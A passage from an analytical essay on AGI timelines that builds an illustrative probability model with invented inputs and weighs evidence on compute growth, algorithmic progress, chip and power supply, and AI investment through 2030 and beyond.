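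In that example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.5 would drop to 1.14 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.91, which is too low to imply one. Davidson thinks the real correction is small because he guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows only a little between measurements. He may be right, but only the companies have the data to check, and he asks them to publish it. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not describe them.

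Genewein and colleagues take a similar view of the longer run. Self-improving AI could in theory grow faster than exponentially, but in practice such growth runs into friction and flattens into an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows where that friction would begin for AI research. METR saw nothing at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of the bottlenecks is also redacted.

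The compute needed to test ideas may be the main obstacle to finding a missing one. Davidson describes a hypothetical design that saves only 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. An automated lab could test a thousand ideas at the smaller scale with a total of 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 took, but might well discard this one. Testing all thousand at the larger scale would take 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 20 times the compute used to train Grok-3. Somebody would therefore have to choose a few ideas for large tests without knowing how they perform at that scale. People still do better than AI on TASTE, the closest thing to a test of that decision.

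## From uncertain requirements to a probability for each date

A forecaster who doesn't know how much compute AGI needs, or whether present methods can reach it, can still estimate how likely it is by a given year. To do this, the forecaster assigns probabilities to each unknown and combines them. The model below shows the arithmetic with invented inputs, so it illustrates how such forecasts behave but is not a forecast itself.

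### A model with invented inputs

The model starts at the end of 2026. It gives a 50% chance that present methods will produce AGI once effective compute is high enough. If so, the requirement lies within 12 orders of magnitude above today's level, with each order equally likely. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by 0.3 orders a year, which is about a doubling. Each year also has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough that brings AGI by another route.

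By the end of 2030, effective compute has covered four of the 12 orders. The chance that scaling has produced AGI by then is

0.5 × 4/12 = 16.7%

The chance of four years without a breakthrough is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. AGI is still missing only if both routes have failed, so the chance that it has arrived is

1 − (1 − 0.167) × 0.815 = 32%

By the end of 2040, effective compute has grown by another three orders of magnitude (0.3 a year for ten years), bringing the total to seven. The scaling route then has a 29.2% chance of having worked, and the chance of 14 years without a breakthrough is 0.95¹⁴, or 48.8%. The probability of AGI by that date is therefore 1 − 0.708 × 0.488, or 65%.

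The range of 12 orders of magnitude is wide but not absurd. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which puts today's level at about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. Twelve orders of magnitude more is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which was Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed to repeat all of evolution.

The model spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, not over amounts, so a requirement of 10 to 100 times today's level is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 times. This choice matters a great deal. If every amount up to a trillion times today's level were equally likely instead, 90% of the probability would fall in the last order of magnitude, and the chance that four more orders of magnitude are enough would be one in a hundred million. That seemingly neutral assumption amounts to near certainty that AGI needs an enormous amount of compute.

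### Changing the inputs

The next table changes the inputs one at a time and then together. The first row is the base case.

| Chance that scaling is enough | Range of the requirement | Chance of a breakthrough each year | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 orders | 5% | 32% | 65% |
| 90% | 12 orders | 5% | 43% | 77% |
| 50% | 6 orders | 5% | 46% | 76% |
| 50% | 12 orders | 15% | 56% | 93% |
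| 90% | 6 orders | 15% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 12 orders | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| 50% | 12 orders | 1% | 20% | 38% |
| 10% | 12 orders | 1% | 7% | 18% |

With one optimistic input, the probability for 2030 is at most 56%, and with two it is at most 67%. All three together give 79%, well short of "almost certainly". To reach 95% by the end of 2030 while keeping the 5% chance of a breakthrough, a forecaster would need to be about 94% sure both that scaling is enough and that the requirement lies within the next four orders of magnitude.

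Confidence that AGI will not come soon requires equally strong assumptions. Someone who doubts only scaling still gets a probability of 21% for 2030, and someone who doubts only breakthroughs gets 20%. Reaching 7% takes strong doubts about both. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, calls it clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. The model doesn't prove that, but it shows what someone has to believe to go below 10%.

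### Why the probability peaks early and has a long tail

In the base case, the most likely single year for AGI to arrive is 2027, with a 9% chance. The chance falls to 7% for 2030, a little over 4% for 2031, and 2.5% for 2040. The median is 2035, eight years after the most likely year, and there is a 17% chance that AGI arrives after 2050.

The early peak has two causes. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is constant, the breakthrough is most likely to arrive in the first year, because one can bring AGI in 2035 only if none came in the eight years before. Effective compute also passes through the possible requirements fastest at the start, and after 2030 each order of magnitude takes more than three years.

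The tail comes partly from this slower growth and partly from the 50% chance that scaling is never enough. In that case AGI requires a breakthrough, and if the chance of one is 5% each year, there is a 13% chance that it takes more than 40 years.

80,000 Hours gives its own rough distribution, which has a similar shape but puts more weight on early dates. It assigns 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It adds that these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

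### If 2030 passes without AGI

In the base case, people should become only slightly more doubtful about scaling if there is no AGI by the end of 2030, although many would conclude that it had failed.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how hope should change as a search continues without success. In their example, there is an 80% chance that an assistant has put a letter in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls to 67%, and after seven it is 33%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% after four drawers and 33% after seven, because fewer drawers remain.

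If L is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already opened, the chance that it is still in there is

L × (n − i) / (n − i × L)

In the model, each order of magnitude of compute corresponds to a drawer. The initial probability that scaling is enough is 50%, spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude. Four of these have been tried without producing artificial general intelligence, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 8 / (12 − 2), or 40%. The lack of a breakthrough doesn't affect this result, because it was equally likely whether or not scaling is enough.

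Between 2027 and 2031, the chance that the next order of magnitude of compute brings AGI rises from 4.2% to 5%. But compute grows by a whole order of magnitude in 2027 and by only 0.3 of one in 2031, so the chance of reaching AGI through scaling in the coming year falls from 4.2% to 1.5%. This differs from the desk example because compute growth slows, as if the searcher began opening drawers much more slowly halfway through.

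The overall chance of AGI within the next ten years is 55% at the end of 2026, and falls to 49% at the end of 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Forecasters whose expectations were more specific should change their minds more. For example, someone who was 90% sure of scaling and expected the requirement to be within six orders of magnitude would go down to 75%.

The model also fixes the chance of a breakthrough at 5%, though four years without one should lower the estimate. A forecaster who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 15% a year expects 8% on average at first, and about 6% after four years without a breakthrough. By 2030 the forecaster will also have much other evidence, such as whether AI has stalled at its 2027 level or is just short of AGI.

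### How long effective compute can keep growing tenfold a year

The assumption of one order of magnitude a year until 2030 is close to current estimates. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold in algorithms. They round the result, 11.25, down to ten and warn that the errors in the three factors compound. 80,000 Hours multiplies fourfold growth in training compute by a threefold gain in algorithms to get 12-fold.

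The supply of computing power is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. They can outgrow the chip supply for now because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the three companies' compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would use all of it within about three years and could then grow only as fast as the total.

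Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considers whether scaling might be limited before 2030 by electric power, chip manufacturing, data, or a "latency wall", the limit that unavoidable delays place on training speed. It concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise finds that existing trends could feasibly continue until then. It identifies the most credible reasons for a departure from those trends as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which would speed up progress.

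*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, estimates that the data centre OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP four years later would require growth of about 2.7-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute would grow by 3.6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2030 instead of four, which would lower the base case's probability for 2030 from 32% to 31%.

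Power may be the tightest of these limits. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI calculated in April 2025 that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but perhaps not the power.

### After 2030

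Several sources of growth run out at about the same time. 80,000 Hours says AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, so after AI chip production doubles once more, it can grow only as fast as the industry builds new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single company, ASML, which might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, compute grows by about 50% a year. Reinforcement learning already uses most of the training compute, so it also has little room for extra growth.

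*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar figure by looking at cost. The Abilene site costs $22–28 billion. If the trend continues, a 2028 training system would cost $140 billion, which is "borderline plausible", and a 2030 system would cost $770 billion. Once spending stops rising, training compute would grow only as computation gets cheaper, by about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

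One reply to the essay argues that this is too pessimistic, because chip production would keep growing and chipmakers' profit margins would shrink. It suggests growth of about 1.56-fold a year. The essay's defense is that removing all the avoidable margins would save less than three of the 22 years. Both growth rates are far below the recent rate of 3.55-fold.

The supply of text is another constraint. Sparse models, which use only a few of their parameters for each token, save compute but need more text. The essay estimates that a very sparse model using 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute would ideally be trained on 400 trillion tokens, more than all of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Developers can repeat good text about five times with little loss, and they can also use video or model-written text. A shortage of text would therefore probably make growth less useful before stopping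 it.

If compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold, or 0.65 orders of magnitude. The model's figure of 0.3 is based on algorithms slowing down too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect this. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so when compute for experiments grows more slowly, algorithms improve proportionally more slowly. If compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls to 29% of what it was. The same reduction turns a threefold yearly gain from algorithms into a 1.4-fold one. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.4 gives about 2.1, or a little over 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

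If algorithms kept improving threefold instead, the 2040 figure would be 73% and not 65%. The 2030 figure wouldn't change.

### The money in late 2026

Growth could also slow well before 2030 if investors lose patience. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also says that doubts about how fast companies can build data centres, and how much they will earn from them, have made asset prices more volatile.

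Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that, by the Bank of England's figures, the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion, and the Bank expects financing needs to rise again in 2027. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices then partly recovered.

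A fall in share prices doesn't by itself stop construction, and revenue may matter more. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing 5.5-fold a year by September 2026, when it exceeded $100 billion a year. Companies growing that fast can pay for much of the next round of chips themselves. They are at risk if growth slows, because they have borrowed on the assumption that it will last.

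A crash in investment would lower the probability of AGI most for early dates. If investment collapsed now and effective compute grew by only 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the model's probability of AGI by 2030 would drop from 32% to 23%, and its probability by 2040 would drop from 65% to 60%. These figures probably understate the effect, because fewer researchers with fewer chips would also make fewer breakthroughs.

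Some of the damage would appear years later. Epoch AI estimates that it takes one to two years to build a data centre, about two to upgrade a chip factory and four to five to build a new one. Not ordering a new factory in 2027 would therefore reduce the supply of chips from about 2031. Because of such delays, Epoch AI thinks a company's first trillion-dollar cluster will come in about 2035, rather than in 2030 as the trend would suggest. It acknowledges that the delays can be shortened, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

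### Soon or much later

When growth slows, the same difference in the requirement makes a larger difference to the date. In the base case, effective compute reaches 1,000 times today's level at the end of 2029, 10,000 times at the end of 2030, 100,000 times in spring 2034, ten million times at the end of 2040, and a trillion times in 2057. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore shifts the date by a year before 2030 and by more than three years afterwards.

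Whitfill and colleagues found this pattern when they applied OpenAI's projections of its compute to METR's time horizons. If the old trend continued, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. The expected slowdown moved that date to 2033. The delay for 80% reliability was seven years, because that milestone was further off and more of the progress towards it fell in the slow period.

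Whitfill and colleagues' dates already look too late. They used the old doubling time of seven months, and at the pace METR now measures, models would reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, before the end of 2027. The lesson about distance still holds, but it now applies to harder milestones. It also depends on their stated assumption that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

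Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates Nvidia's revenue to a level that might correspond to the automation of remote work. Reaching that level would take seven or eight years if revenue keeps growing by a constant percentage, but centuries if it grows by a constant $20 billion a quarter in annualised terms, as it had since early 2023. The essay calls the second estimate clearly too pessimistic, but the same few years of data were compatible with both.

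80,000 Hours concludes that the yearly chance of AGI will fall substantially if AI can't contribute to AI research by some time between 2028 and 2032. This seems right, though the change might not be obvious at first. One reply to *Slowdown After 2028* points out that companies take time to make full use of the compute they already have, so if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, progress might not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

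### More routes, or more missing parts

One general argument for earlier AGI dates is that AGI can arrive in several ways, so it should come sooner than an estimate based on any one of them. A general argument for later dates is that AGI needs several things at once.

Yudkowsky makes the first argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Researchers look for whatever is cheapest and quickest, so by 2040 they will have found "some route that you don't know how to take". Knowledge is rarely lost, so the cost of the cheapest known method can fall but will rarely rise. An estimate based on a method known today is therefore predictably too high, and adding equal error bars on both sides doesn't correct it.

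He gave mixture-of-experts, the technique behind sparse models, as an example of something that might reduce the compute needed, though he didn't expect it to work. DeepSeek-V3 uses it, so the compute needed did fall partly because of a technique he had doubted. But the growth of effective compute already includes savings like this as algorithmic progress, so anyone who also counts them as a separate route to AGI counts them twice.

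The second argument also has good examples. 80,000 Hours lists things that might hold AGI back, including the need for continual learning, years of data from real workplaces, and robots that let AI learn by doing, as well as unforeseen problems. In her 2020 report, Cotra suggested that reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. This was one reason she assumed that algorithms would improve slowly, an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

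The model can show how strong each argument is. The table leaves the scaling route unchanged and varies only what a breakthrough involves.

| Apart from scaling, AGI arrives after | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| two breakthroughs, one after the other, each with a 5% chance a year | 18% | 40% |
| one breakthrough with a 5% chance a year (base case) | 32% | 65% |
| either of two independent breakthroughs, each with a 5% chance a year | 45% | 83% |

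Both arguments are valid, and either can be made to give almost any answer. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working by 2030, the chance that at least one works is 41%. But if all five would fail for the same reason, for instance because none of them lets a model learn on the job, the chance is still 10%. Similarly, if five necessary parts each have a 50% chance of being ready, the chance of having all five is only 3% if they are independent, but 50% if one idea would supply them all.

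A forecast based only on the list of parts AGI needs will usually be too pessimistic, because there may be several routes to AGI and many parts have substitutes, such as written notes for lasting memory. Counting only the routes usually makes a forecast too optimistic, because each route needs several parts. Suppose there are three independent routes, and each needs three independent parts with a 50% chance apiece. Each route then has a 12.5% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 33%.

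### Where the model is weakest

The flat range's bounds are arbitrary. No evidence rules out a requirement 13 orders of magnitude above today's level, or shows that every order below that is equally likely. A comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* gives a bell-shaped alternative for transformative AI, centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Today's effective compute, also measured against 2023 algorithms, is very roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. Using this curve instead of the flat range, and ruling out the levels of compute that companies have already tried, gives 37% for 2030 and 71% for 2040. These figures differ only modestly from the flat range's, but halving that range to six orders moved the 2030 figure by 14 points, and there is no good way to choose between the two ranges.

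Another flaw is the fixed growth rate, which Hobbhahn also criticised in Cotra's report. The base case gives 25% if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until 2030, and 39% if it grows by one and a half. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is still 32%, because a flat range gives every order of magnitude the same weight, but reporting only the average hides how much the result depends on the growth rate.

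Correlation between the inputs probably matters more. The model treats them as independent, but if AI is good at research, growth is likely to be faster and breakthroughs more frequent, and the requirement may be lower. Suppose there is an even chance that all three inputs in the table of variations are optimistic (90%, six orders of magnitude and 15%) or all three are pessimistic (10%, 12 orders of magnitude and 1%). The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 43%, which is higher than in the base case, but the chance by the end of 2040 is lower, at 59%. The chance that AGI arrives in the ten years between those dates is 15%, compared with 33% in the base case. Correlated inputs therefore make AGI more likely to arrive either soon or much later, even without a slowdown in compute.

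The model also leaves out anything that would stop AI development, such as a ban or a war over Taiwan. The 5% for breakthroughs has to cover routes that nobody has thought of, for which there can be no data. Yudkowsky says that a distribution of this kind "reflects your ignorance and subjective state of mind", so somebody who knows more may reasonably have a narrower one. But anyone who claims to know more should be able to say which input they know better and how they found out.
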